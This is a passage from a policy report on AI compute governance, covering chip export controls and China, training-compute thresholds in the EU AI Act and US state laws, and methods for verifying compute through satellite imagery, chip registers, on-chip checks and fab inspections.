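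These controls reduce two terms in the wafer formula, the number of wafers and the share of good dies. SMIC still reached 7 nanometres by using older lithography machines several times on each layer. This method is slow and lowers yield, which is one reason a Chinese wafer provides so little compute. If controls kept SMIC's yield at the 35 percent estimated earlier for the Ascend 950, China would get half as many chips as it would at 70 percent, the same loss as closing half its lines.

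Tool controls work slowly because a fab keeps the machines it already has. BIS therefore also restricts spare parts and servicing. It brought in its 2022 rule with almost no notice so that Chinese fabs could not stockpile equipment first. Tool controls are harder to design around than a TPP limit because regulators don't have to predict which chip a seller will design next. They are also blunter, since they affect phone chips as well as AI chips.

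Foreign foundries are a third route. After Huawei obtained TSMC dies through Sophgo, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) required foundries to presume that any advanced logic chip from an unapproved designer was a restricted AI chip. One way to overturn the presumption was for an approved packaging company to confirm that the chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors, compared with 80 billion in an H100. A foundry can check a transistor count from the design files, whereas a customer could misstate the chip's speed. The November 2026 rule limited how some designers could overturn the presumption.

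### What a cap in dollars or watts would do

If BIS had written the diffusion rule's national cap in dollars, the 50,000 H100s it allowed would have become a cap of $1.3 billion at 2025 prices. A country that spent that money on GB300s would get the total processing performance (TPP) of about 116,000 H100s. Nvidia could also fit more chips under the cap by lowering its prices, and its profit margins are large enough to allow this. A dollar cap would thus reward Nvidia for selling capped countries more compute per dollar, when the purpose of the control is to limit how much compute they get.

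A limit on total watts would have the same defect, because it would allow the most computing power to buyers with the newest chips. Fifty thousand H100s need about 87 megawatts of facility power. The same power would run enough GB300s to match the total processing performance (TPP) of about 115,000 H100s, or enough Rubin chips to match about 169,000. A power limit on each chip would work no better. A 400-watt limit would have stopped the 700-watt H100 but allowed the H100 version for ordinary servers, which is 84 percent as fast.

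BIS asks H200 exporters to declare each chip's peak power but does not limit it. A data center's power use could still help check its claim to hold few chips, even though power is a bad way to decide which chips can be exported.

### Whether slower chips slow China

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until November 2026, spent years arguing for sales to China. In April 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that conceding the market would be "a disservice to our country" (Technopolis News, *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026). The argument is that Chinese developers who cannot buy American chips will buy Huawei's, and that those sales will pay for Huawei's next designs and build up its software. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, made a similar case, saying that controlled H200 sales "will strengthen the American technology ecosystem" (ArentFox Schiff, *BIS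 Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*). The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Kessler pressed staff to speed up the approvals.

Critics answer that Chinese laboratories lack compute more than anything else. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China, objected to selling the H20 to China in 2025 because it was better at inference than anything China could make. *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips to China*, a forum post, makes the same complaint about the H200, which it calls six times as powerful as the H20. The H200 has 6.7 times the H20's TPP but only 20 percent more memory bandwidth.

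If Huawei is short of customers, American chip sales to China take business from it. If it is short of parts, it sells everything it can make anyway, and each imported chip adds to China's total. The evidence for 2026 points to a parts shortage, because Epoch AI estimates that the supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) limits Huawei's output. Measured by total 8-bit speed, one quarter's H200 sales equalled about a tenth of the 1.5 million chips that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make this year, if those chips are all about as fast as an Ascend 950.

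The case for sales is stronger in the long run, because Chinese memory makers are expanding and Huawei will eventually need buyers. But it assumes that the Chinese government would let its companies come to depend on Nvidia, and the import limits on the H200 suggest that it would not. Selling slower chips to China seems to help it in the short run. It is much less certain that the sales would delay China's chip industry later, and China's import policy may matter more than American license terms.

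### China's draft controls

China has also begun to write export controls on AI, but it lists types of technology, whereas the American rules count operations per second. On October 16, 2026, its commerce ministry proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, including ones involving models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft covers deploying a restricted model overseas, but not foreign users' access through a website, an app or a programming interface.

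That leaves remote use open, which the United States has just restricted. A foreign company could use a Chinese model running in China without limit, while a Chinese company renting more than 12 million TPP abroad would now create a licensing problem for its supplier. Technology already public through open-source releases or papers is exempt, and later open-source exports would get simplified licensing. Until the final list takes effect, exporters must register transfers of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

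## Which unit should decide which developers the law covers?

Export rules apply to finished chips, but AI safety laws apply to developers, who need to know before training a model whether the law will cover it. Most of these laws use the number of computing operations to decide, and some add a test of the company's size. A few European duties depend on electricity use instead.

| Law | Threshold | Status |
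|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 1e25 FLOP to train a model | duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 1e26 operations to train a model, or a cluster with a peak of 1e20 operations per second | revoked in January 2025 |
| California SB 53 | 1e26 operations, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | in force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | same as California | in force from January 2027 |
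| Illinois SB 315 | same as California | in force from January 2027, with audits from 2028 |
| EU Energy Efficiency Directive | data centers with 500 kilowatts of IT power | yearly reports since 2024 |

### Thresholds in operations

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 1e25 FLOP poses "systemic risk". Its provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the threshold. The provider must also test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. A provider can contest the presumption, and the Commission can designate a model that used less compute as posing systemic risk. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

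The threshold for counting as general-purpose at all is much lower. The Commission applies the label to models that took more than 1e23 FLOP to train and can generate language, images or video. It first proposed 1e22 and raised it after a public consultation, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. At 50 percent utilization, 1e23 FLOP takes about 56,000 hours on one H100, which would cost roughly $70,000 to $140,000 at the long-contract rents given earlier. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reports that Epoch AI had already identified at least 201 such models when the guidelines came out.

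In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 (2023) required companies to report models trained with more than 1e26 integer or floating-point operations. The threshold was 1e23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Companies also had to report any cluster in a single data center that had fast internal links and a theoretical peak of 1e20 operations per second. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

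The cluster test applied even to owners who had not trained any model. The order did not specify a number format. Reaching the 1e20 threshold takes about 101,000 H100s at 16 bits but only about 50,500 at 8 bits, so the example cluster of 100,000 H100s would have been just below the threshold at 16 bits and about twice the threshold at 8 bits. A fixed capacity threshold also covers smaller sites as chips improve. At 8 bits, reaching 1e20 takes about 88 megawatts of facility power with H100s but would take about 26 megawatts with Rubin chips.

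### Compute and revenue in three states

California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as a broadly capable model trained with more than 1e26 operations (*California SB 53*, 2025, in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws). The total includes operations the developer uses in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. Every developer of such a model must publish basic information when it releases one and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days.

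Companies that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and summarize their risk assessments.

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* use the same two tests in nearly the same words. Both require incident reports within 72 hours. Illinois also requires companies above the revenue threshold to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the Illinois law in July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

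McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* notes that the 1e26 figure matches the one in Executive Order 14110, so the number remains in use after the order itself has ended. Developers release their models nationwide, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that the three states have in effect set a national standard.

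California's definition depends on the computing power that a developer itself "has used, or intends to use", so a startup that lightly fine-tunes another company's frontier model probably does not become a frontier developer.

### Why lawmakers dropped the cost of training

Earlier state bills measured a developer's size by what it spent on training. California's SB 1047 (2024) covered models that took more than 1e26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, arguing that focusing on the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security. SB 53 replaced the cost of training with company revenue. Legislators first set the revenue threshold at $100 million, then raised it to $500 million in response to opposition, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025).

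New York kept a cost test for longer. An early version of its bill, published by the New York State Senate, covered models that used more than 1e26 operations and had a compute cost above $100 million. Developers had to calculate this cost from the average published price of cloud computing in the United States at the start of training. Using a standard price avoided the problem described in the dollar section, where the same run cost $150 million or $2.6 billion depending on the accounting method.

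The definition still left the developer to assess the average price, which could decide whether the bill applied. On H100s at 40 percent utilization, 1e26 FLOP takes about 70 million chip-hours. At $1.30 an hour the run costs $91 million, below the bill's $100 million threshold, but at $2.50 it costs $176 million and is covered. Even at the higher price, the cost would fall below the threshold within two years if price-performance grew 49 percent a year.

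When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the New York bill in December 2025, she objected that it would impose "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that amendments signed in March 2026 aligned the law with California's. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) confirms that the state dropped the cost test at the same time. The state probably did so mainly to match California's law, though the new tests are also easier to apply.

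A later version of the original New York State Senate bill also covered models made by distillation (training a smaller model on a larger one's output) if the compute for the smaller model cost more than $5 million. The final law has no such rule, so it doesn't cover a distilled model that took less than 1e26 operations to train, however capable the model is.

### Duties based on power and energy

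The EU's Energy Efficiency Directive requires operators to report each year on data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of installed IT power, enough for about 345 H100s or 130 Rubin chips. The directive applies to banks and web hosts as well as AI companies. A developer that rents its chips doesn't have to report, because the duty falls on whoever runs the building.

The AI Act also requires providers of general-purpose models to document a model's energy consumption, which they can estimate from the compute they used if they don't know it. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a submission in the German parliament's lobby register, argues that this duty supports compute thresholds, since providers will have to track training compute anyway.

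Energy works better for disclosure than for deciding which models a law covers. A training run of 1e25 FLOP at 8 bits and 50 percent utilization uses about 4.9 gigawatt-hours of facility energy on H100s but only 1.4 on Rubin chips. If the law set its threshold at 4.9 gigawatt-hours, a developer with Rubin chips could use more than three times as much compute as one with H100s before reaching it.

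### How a developer works out its figure

If a developer in Europe trains a model on 8,000 H100s for 30 days, the chips can perform at most 2.05e25 FLOP at 16-bit precision. The Commission's hardware formula multiplies this maximum by the utilization rate, so the developer's legal status depends on that rate.

| Utilization | Training compute | Above 1e25? |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 6.2e24 | no |
| 40% | 8.2e24 | no |
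| 50% | 1.03e25 | yes |
| 60% | 1.23e25 | yes |

This model would cross the threshold at about 49 percent hardware utilization. The Commission's worked examples assume 50 percent, which would put the model above the threshold. Meta reported 38 to 43 percent for Llama 3.1 405B, and utilization in that range would put this model below it.

The developer can check the result from the model's architecture. If the model has 120 billion parameters, all active for every token, and trained on 12 trillion tokens, the formula 6 × parameters × tokens gives 8.6e24 FLOP. That implies the chips ran at about 42 percent utilization, not the assumed 50 percent. But with the Commission's 30 percent margin of error, a provider could report 8.6e24 in good faith even if the true figure was 1.1e25.

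The developer also has to decide which operations to count. The Commission's general rule is to include all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, including compute used to generate synthetic data that the developer did not publish, even if it discarded some of that data. Suppose the developer had another model of the same size write 6 trillion tokens and kept the best tenth for training. Generating all 6 trillion took about 1.4e24 FLOP, at two operations per parameter for each token, which raises the total to 1.01e25, just above the threshold. If the developer counted only the tokens it kept, the total would be 8.8e24.

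Several large uses of compute do not count toward the threshold, including failed experiments, safety tests, the training of reward models (which score another model's answers during reinforcement learning) and the training of a larger model used for distillation. A developer could therefore use far more than 1e25 FLOP on a project and still produce a model below the threshold.

Combining models can make a larger difference. Erben and colleagues consider a developer who joins ten models, each trained with 1e25 FLOP, into a mixture-of-experts model, which activates only some of its parts for each token. They would count only the largest of the ten, or 1e25 FLOP, because combining models this way does not necessarily create new abilities. They acknowledge that a developer could use this rule to hide compute. The Commission's guidelines count the compute used to train all the combined weights,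 which gives 1e26 FLOP. This rule is harder to exploit, but it may overstate what the combined model can do.

### Training compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation*, give the most detailed defense of using training compute in law. They argue that regulators should use it to choose which models to look at, and then use tests of the model itself to determine what the developer must do about the risks. Regulators in other fields already work this way. The US Environmental Protection Agency, for example, first checks whether the concentration of a contaminant exceeds a set level, and carries out a full ecological risk assessment only if it does.

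Heim and Koessler favor training compute partly because developers and regulators can know it early. A developer can estimate it before buying any computing time, but can't test a model's abilities until the model exists. Compute is also easy to calculate, and outsiders may be able to check it. A developer can't easily reduce it without making the model worse, but could deliberately lower a benchmark score. Because compute tracks cost, a high threshold excludes small developers. Heim and Koessler estimate that a run of 1e25 operations costs about $7 million and one of 1e26 about $70 million, assuming $1.80 an hour for an H100.

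Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a crude measure of danger. More compute usually lowers a model's loss, lower loss usually brings more capability, and more capability usually brings more risk, but each of these relationships is loose. Risk also depends on who uses a model and how well society can defend itself. They consider capability tests and effective compute better guides to risk, but too hard to measure to use as a first filter.

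The weakest part of their 2024 proposal is the advice to count only pretraining. They argued that fine-tuning usually took about 1 percent as much compute as pretraining, and that measuring compute again for every new version would be impractical. The highest share they knew of was about 14 percent, apart from a small robotics model whose fine-tuning took about twice as much compute as its pretraining. But they also cited estimates that improvements made after pretraining could help a model as much as using 5 to 20 times the training compute. Under a pretraining-only rule, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 would have counted about the same, despite the 22-point gap in their capability scores.

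In a 2025 study for the Commission's research service, Erben, Heim and colleagues recommend counting all compute that directly updates a model's parameters, including reinforcement learning. They note that DeepSeek spent about 20 percent of the compute budget for its R1 model on post-training. All three state laws also count reinforcement learning. Including it is an improvement but only a partial solution, because a small amount of extra compute can produce a large gain in capability.

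### Critics and updates

Sara Hooker, a machine learning researcher, argued in 2024 that compute is a poor guide to risk and that fixed thresholds would soon be obsolete. Heim and Koessler reply that she overlooks the limited role they give compute, as a filter that leads to further tests. Their reply is convincing for models above the threshold, which get a closer look, but weaker for dangerous models below it, which the filter screens out unless the law has another way to reach them. The Commission can designate such models itself, but the definitions in the three state laws depend entirely on operations.

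The submission in the German lobby register supports using compute "for now" but argues that developers should have an alternative based on capabilities. It acknowledges that existing benchmarks are too unstable to provide legal certainty. The Commission likewise calls training compute an "imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities" but the best available.

Critics also disagree about whether thresholds should rise or fall. Erben and colleagues recommend raising the EU's threshold to 1e26 so regulators can focus on the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They forecast that 25 to 2,007 models would exceed 1e25, depending on the date (between August 2025 and August 2026) and the assumptions. If the largest training runs keep growing four- to fivefold a year, the threshold would need to double about every six months to keep covering roughly the same number of models.

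A regulator that wanted to cover every model with a given dangerous ability would instead have to lower the threshold as algorithms improved. Erben and colleagues reject this as a normal response because it would bring in many older models that pose little risk. Their approach suits a regulator that wants early warning of new abilities, but not one worried about an ability that has already spread, such as helping someone make a biological weapon.

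The laws also differ in who can change the threshold. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions by January 1, 2027, and annually after that, but it can only make recommendations to the legislature. It must consider whether developers can tell early and easily that the law covers them, and whether outsiders can verify this. These criteria favor compute over capability tests. Legislators removed an earlier provision that would have let the attorney general adjust the definition of a covered developer. By contrast, Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes that New York gives its regulators direct power to make rules.

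### Three years of cheaper compute

Suppose $100 million buys a 1e26 FLOP training run in year 0. If hardware price-performance improves 1.5-fold a year and algorithms improve threefold a year, the rates used earlier, thresholds written in FLOP and in dollars soon diverge.

| Year | Cost of 1e26 FLOP | FLOP that $100 million buys | FLOP needed to match the year-0 model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million | 1.0e26 | 1.0e26 |
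| 1 | $67 million | 1.5e26 | 3.3e25 |
| 2 | $44 million | 2.3e26 | 1.1e25 |
| 3 | $30 million | 3.4e26 | 3.7e24 |

By year 3, a developer just below the FLOP threshold would have 27 times the effective compute of the year-0 model, and one just below the dollar threshold would have 91 times as much. If algorithms improved only 1.8-fold a year, the figures would be about 6 and 20. Matching the year-0 model in year 3 would cost about $1.1 million and take 3.7e24 FLOP, which is below even the EU's threshold.

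The next table applies the tests to four imaginary developers whose budgets and revenues stay constant. The last column shows when a developer that meets the FLOP test would also meet the $500 million revenue test and so face the heavier state duties.

| Developer | 1e26 FLOP test | $100 million cost test | FLOP and revenue tests together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large laboratory: $1 billion per run, $20 billion revenue | years 0–3 | years 0–3 | years 0–3 |
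| Software company: $50 million per run, $700 million revenue | from year 2 | never | from year 2 |
| Research startup: $150 million per run, $20 million revenue | years 0–3 | years 0–3 | never |
| Small company: $2 million per run, $5 million revenue | never | never | never |

A fixed FLOP threshold covers more developers each year because compute gets cheaper. A fixed dollar threshold keeps covering the same developers but exempts increasingly capable models. Revenue doesn't depend on the price of compute, and a revenue test can change a developer's duties even if its models stay the same. The software company would move into the heavier group in year 2 because compute had become cheaper, while the research startup would stay out as long as its revenue was low.

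None of these thresholds covers the small company, although by year 3 its model could match the one that cost $100 million to train in year 0. Lowering the FLOP threshold to about 3e24 would cover the company, but also the developers of a very large number of harmless models. Testing models directly, or giving a regulator the power to designate them, would suit this case better.

The startup's exemption is easier to fix. A company that can spend $150 million on one training run can afford to write a safety framework, but California's law would only require the startup to publish basic information and report incidents. New York's original bill would have covered the startup because it applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models. States could cover developers that meet either the revenue test or a similar spending test, and keep using the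 threshold of 1e26 operations to decide which models count.

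## Which unit can outsiders verify?

Companies supply most of the figures that compute thresholds and export rules depend on, so an inspector or a foreign government needs a way to check them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides this job in two, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does for nuclear sites. Inspectors first check that an organization's declaration is correct, then that it is complete. The second check is harder because inspectors must rule out undeclared sites.

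The table shows what outsiders can learn about each unit. The error column covers honest mistakes in measurement, not deception.

| Unit | What outsiders can observe | Typical error | Whose help they need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watts | cooling equipment, generators and substations | within a factor of 1.4 in 80 percent of cases | nobody's for large sites, utilities' for small ones |
| Chips | makers' sales and owners' declarations | about a fifth of world supply has no known corporate owner | chip makers and owners |
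| Dollars | accounts, share filings and customs records | a factor of two to four when converted to capacity | regulators, banks and customs offices |
| Wafers | the output of a few known plants | a factor of 1.7 from die yield alone | the manufacturer and its government |
| Training FLOP | very little from outside | a factor of three from utilization alone | the developer |

### How analysts estimate a site's power

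Outsiders can learn the most about power, because a large data center has to get rid of its heat. Epoch AI publishes the five-step method behind its data center database.

1. Analysts find the site from news reports, local records and satellite images. Free images from Sentinel-2, a European satellite, are sharp enough to show cleared land and new roofs. Cooling units, rows of backup generators and a substation together distinguish a data center from a warehouse or factory.
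2. They buy a sharper image, ideally with pixels of 30 centimetres or less, identify the type of cooling equipment and count the units and fans.
3. They estimate how much heat each unit can remove. Epoch AI's model predicts this from the type of unit, the number and size of its fans and its floor area, using the specifications of hundreds of products.
4. They convert cooling capacity to power with the formula below.
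5. They compare the result with other evidence. US operators normally need an air quality permit for diesel backup generators, and the application lists how many they plan and how large. The generators' total capacity often matches the site's peak demand, though at the largest AI sites it is increasingly lower. Substations, gas turbines and grid operators' announcements of new customers provide further estimates.

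IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting, which the cooling system also removes. Facility power is IT power multiplied by the peak PUE.

Product specifications suggest that a cooling unit's real capacity could be anywhere from half to twice what the model predicts, depending on how the operator runs it. The model has been more accurate than that in practice. At a Google data center in Omaha, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers, each with two 5.5-metre fans, and estimated 210.5 megawatts of cooling. The water flow stated in a permit corresponds to about 212 megawatts. Where Epoch AI had another estimate for comparison, the model's figure was between 77 and 118 percent of it. These comparisons slightly overstate the model's accuracy, because Epoch AI had adjusted it to fit the same data. More broadly,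 Epoch AI estimates that 80 percent of its IT power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

Misidentifying the equipment causes larger errors. Epoch AI once estimated 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft data center in Wisconsin, far too much for a building of its size, because it had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside, so the model does not cover them, although a single building can hold tens of thousands of chips. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* adds that Epoch AI's published method does not explain in detail how to read the images, and that SemiAnalysis sells its model privately. Another analyst would therefore struggle to reproduce either group's estimates exactly.

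Converting power to chips adds another error. If Epoch AI does not know which chips a site uses, it assumes the owner installed the chips bought a quarter earlier. A 100-megawatt computing hall would hold about 69,000 H100e if filled with H100s and about 107,000 if filled with GB300s, so guessing the wrong chip can cause a larger error than misjudging the cooling.

### Colossus 2

Outsiders can compare SpaceX's claims about its Colossus 2 data center in Memphis with several other records. By August 22, 2025, SemiAnalysis had counted 119 chillers there, with about 200 megawatts of cooling capacity, which it estimated was enough for roughly 110,000 GB200 chips (*xAI's Colossus 2 First Gigawatt Datacenter*). SpaceX later reported about 110,000 chips and 210 megawatts in its S-1, the document a company files with US regulators before selling shares.

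Public statements have been less reliable. In January 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* reported that satellite images suggested only about 350 megawatts of cooling. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* puts the site's operating IT power at 239 megawatts that month, 490 in April and 946 in June. Epoch AI calculated the June figure by adding 14 percent for other equipment to the chip power given in the S-1. That figure may be slightly high, because Epoch AI also estimated about 850 megawatts from the cooling equipment and about 900 from the gas turbines.

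On November 29, 2026, Elon Musk wrote that a new connection to the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the region's federal power company, would add "almost a gigawatt". Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 2* (2026) found only one TVA approval on record for the site's owner, from August, for a load of more than 100 megawatts. Both figures could be accurate because the approval gives only a minimum and Musk did not say when the power would be available.

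The local utility's records would have misled an inspector more. The utility supplied less than 160 megawatts to the company's two Memphis campuses combined, under a fifth of Epoch AI's June estimate for Colossus 2 alone. Most of the power came from the company's own gas turbines across the state line in Mississippi. A government that relied on utility bills would have missed most of one of the world's largest AI data centers, even though a single satellite image would have shown it.

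Permits can be incomplete too. At the older Colossus 1 site, the company had a permit for 15 turbines, but aerial photographs showed 35 at the peak, according to Cleanview, which tracks energy and data center projects.

### The smallest site that outsiders can find

Epoch AI's database of 99 sites covers about 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 percent interval of 30 to 79 percent. Much of the rest is probably in smaller data centers, which are harder to find. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes how the visible signs of a site disappear at smaller sizes.

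| Site size | Power | Cooling equipment outside | Where else such equipment is common |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100e | 10 MW | cooling towers or large chiller plants | much larger buildings |
| 1,000 H100e | 1 MW | air-cooled chillers | hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
| 100 H100e | 0.1 MW | ordinary air-conditioning units | 43 percent of US commercial buildings |

In one test, image-recognition software found every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size. The sample was small, but the result fits the differences in cooling equipment between large and small data centers.

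Because the limit is on power, the amount of compute that can escape notice grows as chips become more energy-efficient. By the ratios used earlier, 10 megawatts of facility power can run about 5,700 H100s, or enough Rubin chips to match about 19,000 H100s.

Electricity records could help outsiders find smaller sites if the utility cooperates. A data center draws nearly constant power day and night, but so do cryptocurrency mines, cold stores and telephone exchanges. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that 10,000 to 30,000 data centers worldwide draw more than 0.1 megawatts, and millions of ordinary businesses draw about that much. They also conclude that outsiders could not rule out a site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e if a state were hiding it.

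### Sales records and chip registers

Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors count chips rather than measure electricity consumption. Electricity has many other uses, so accounting for it would mean monitoring activities unrelated to AI. High-end AI chips have few other uses, and large numbers of them take up a lot of space.

Sales records are better for identifying who owns AI chips than where the chips are. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that owned them. Epoch AI attributed about 1.1 million of the other 4.5 million to China without naming owners. These figures are probably in H100-equivalents, not physical chips, because the total is very close to the 20 million H100e estimated earlier for the end of 2025.

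A chip register would also record where the chips are. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) proposes that governments give every advanced AI chip a unique identifier and regularly report its location to an international organization. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) suggests that governments start sooner by tracking resales and requiring large compute providers to report where their data centers are. Governments could also pay universities and startups to keep their chips in large facilities, which would leave fewer places to inspect.

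With a complete register, inspectors could check a random sample. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, builds a monitoring system on this idea. The chance that the sample includes at least one chip used in a violation is:

Chance of detection = 1 − (1 − share of chips used in the violation)^(number of chips inspected)

Suppose a company has 100,000 chips and uses 1,000 of them for a banned training run. Inspecting 300 chips at random would catch the run 95 percent of the time. If the run used only 100 chips, the same inspection would catch it 26 percent of the time. Sampling therefore works well against large runs, but only if the chips are on the register.

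### Smuggled chips

Smugglers have probably taken 100,000 to 1 million H100s into China, according to an estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Even 100,000 H100s, working together at 40 percent utilization, would perform 1e25 FLOP, the EU's threshold for systemic risk, in about three days. The estimate does not imply that anyone has gathered them in one place.

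Koopmanschap and Barten expect further research to trace all but about a million of the 4.5 million chips without a known corporate owner. That million is a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. Many of the remaining chips probably belong to small companies that no analyst has identified, so the number is not an estimate of smuggling.

The draft treaty suggests monitoring repair shops and resellers as well as smugglers. A government looking for private stockpiles can demand sales records from distributors, and a foreign government could use the same records to spot a secret state project that bought its chips through ordinary channels.

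### Checks built into chips

A trusted server can check a chip's location by sending it a message and timing the reply, which the chip signs with a signature that only it can produce. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 5 milliseconds or less, the chip must be within about 500 kilometres of the server. The method could show that a chip was still in Singapore rather than Shanghai, but not which building it was in.

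Scher and colleagues note that today's chips would need a firmware update to report their location, which owners could decline to install. They also doubt that the chips' security would withstand a determined state. They expect robust mechanisms to take two to five years to develop, citing earlier research.

Under Shavit's proposal, a chip's firmware would occasionally save a copy of the part of the neural network in its memory. The developer would keep a record of the training run, and inspectors would check that repeating parts of the run reproduced the saved copies. This would let them learn how much compute the run used without taking the developer's data away.

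Baker and colleagues consider on-chip checks potentially the most precise verification method, but warn that current hardware is not secure enough. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 across its own and AMD's technologies for protecting data during computation. Replacing 4 million H100s with more secure chips would cost about $120 billion. Baker and colleagues suggest adding separate power sensors and network monitors to existing chips, since specialists could design those devices for security alone. Most of this equipment does not exist yet.

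Tests so far are small. In a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, the UK's AI Security Institute evaluated a model while keeping both sides' information confidential. Some simpler checks are already law, such as the laboratory tests in the US terms for selling H200s to China.

### Accounts and customs records

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) says that customs data and financial intelligence need little new research because governments already use both. Customs records could show that a country had imported servers its companies never declared, but not where the servers went next.

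Share filings can be unusually precise, as SpaceX's was about Colossus 2. But companies file them only if they want to sell shares in the United States, and government projects don't publish such accounts.

Baker and colleagues treat financial audits as a supplement because a determined state could forge documents. They also suggest checking whether a company's reported use of compute is plausible. For example, if an AI company said it had used $1 billion of compute on weather simulations, inspectors would have good reason to ask why.

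### Inspecting fabs

Fabs are the easiest sites to find but among the hardest to enter without permission. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that nobody could secretly build a fab for the most advanced AI chips today, because these plants are too large and complex. Only a handful of plants make the parts, so inspectors would have few sites to cover.

Inspectors who counted only the wafers entering a fab would not know how many chips came out, because die yield varies widely. Counting finished packages after testing would remove that uncertainty. Inspectors would also need to identify each chip, since most advanced wafers become products other than AI chips. The draft treaty would therefore require tracking AI chips through fabrication, memory production, testing, packaging and assembly, until their owners installed them in declared data centers. It would halt production at any plant inspectors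 could not monitor.

Secretly changing a chip's design would also be hard. A hardware specialist told Baker and colleagues that such a change normally requires several approvals and leaves a paper trail, which means many employees would know about it.

Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips but, for political reasons, could not easily sign the treaty. Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent the IAEA's inspections of Taiwan's nuclear facilities, which take place even though Taiwan is not a party to the nuclear non-proliferation treaty. Factory inspections also provide no information about the millions of chips that manufacturers have already sold.

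### What the main proposals count

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international agreements. Seven include a register of chip locations, six use satellite images, and five monitor electricity. Only three include fab inspections and two include financial intelligence. The table shows how four leading proposals would work.

| Proposal | Main unit | Main checks |
|---|---|---|
| Shavit | chips | logs on chips, random inspections, supply-chain records |
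| Wasil and colleagues | no single unit | ten methods, from customs data to chip-based reporting |
| Baker and colleagues | chips and their use | on-chip features, external sensors, staff interviews, whistleblowers |
| Scher and colleagues | H100e and training FLOP | chip register, inspections, production monitoring |

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues has the strictest hardware limit. Any cluster above 16 H100e would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. Governments would submit a register of these clusters within 120 days, update it every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. The treaty would also ban training runs above 1e24 FLOP and require approval for runs above 1e22 FLOP. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach 1e22 FLOP and about two years to reach 1e24.

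The limit is measured in total processing performance (TPP), so it would allow fewer chips as hardware improved. It allows 16 H100s, four B300s or one Rubin chip. The draft also caps a cluster's memory at 1,280 gigabytes, the amount in 16 H100s. This second test reduces the number of weakened H20 chips an owner could keep outside the system from more than 100 to 13.

The treaty's limit is also about 600 times smaller than the sites that satellites can reliably find. Scher and colleagues expect authorities to register clusters above 10,000 H100e on the first day and those above 100 by day 100, but the smallest only in the second year. They say finding clusters below 100 H100e may be quite difficult. A hidden site with 10,000 H100s could complete a banned training run in little more than a day. For clusters between that size and the legal limit, the treaty would depend on sales records, inspections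 and whistleblowers.

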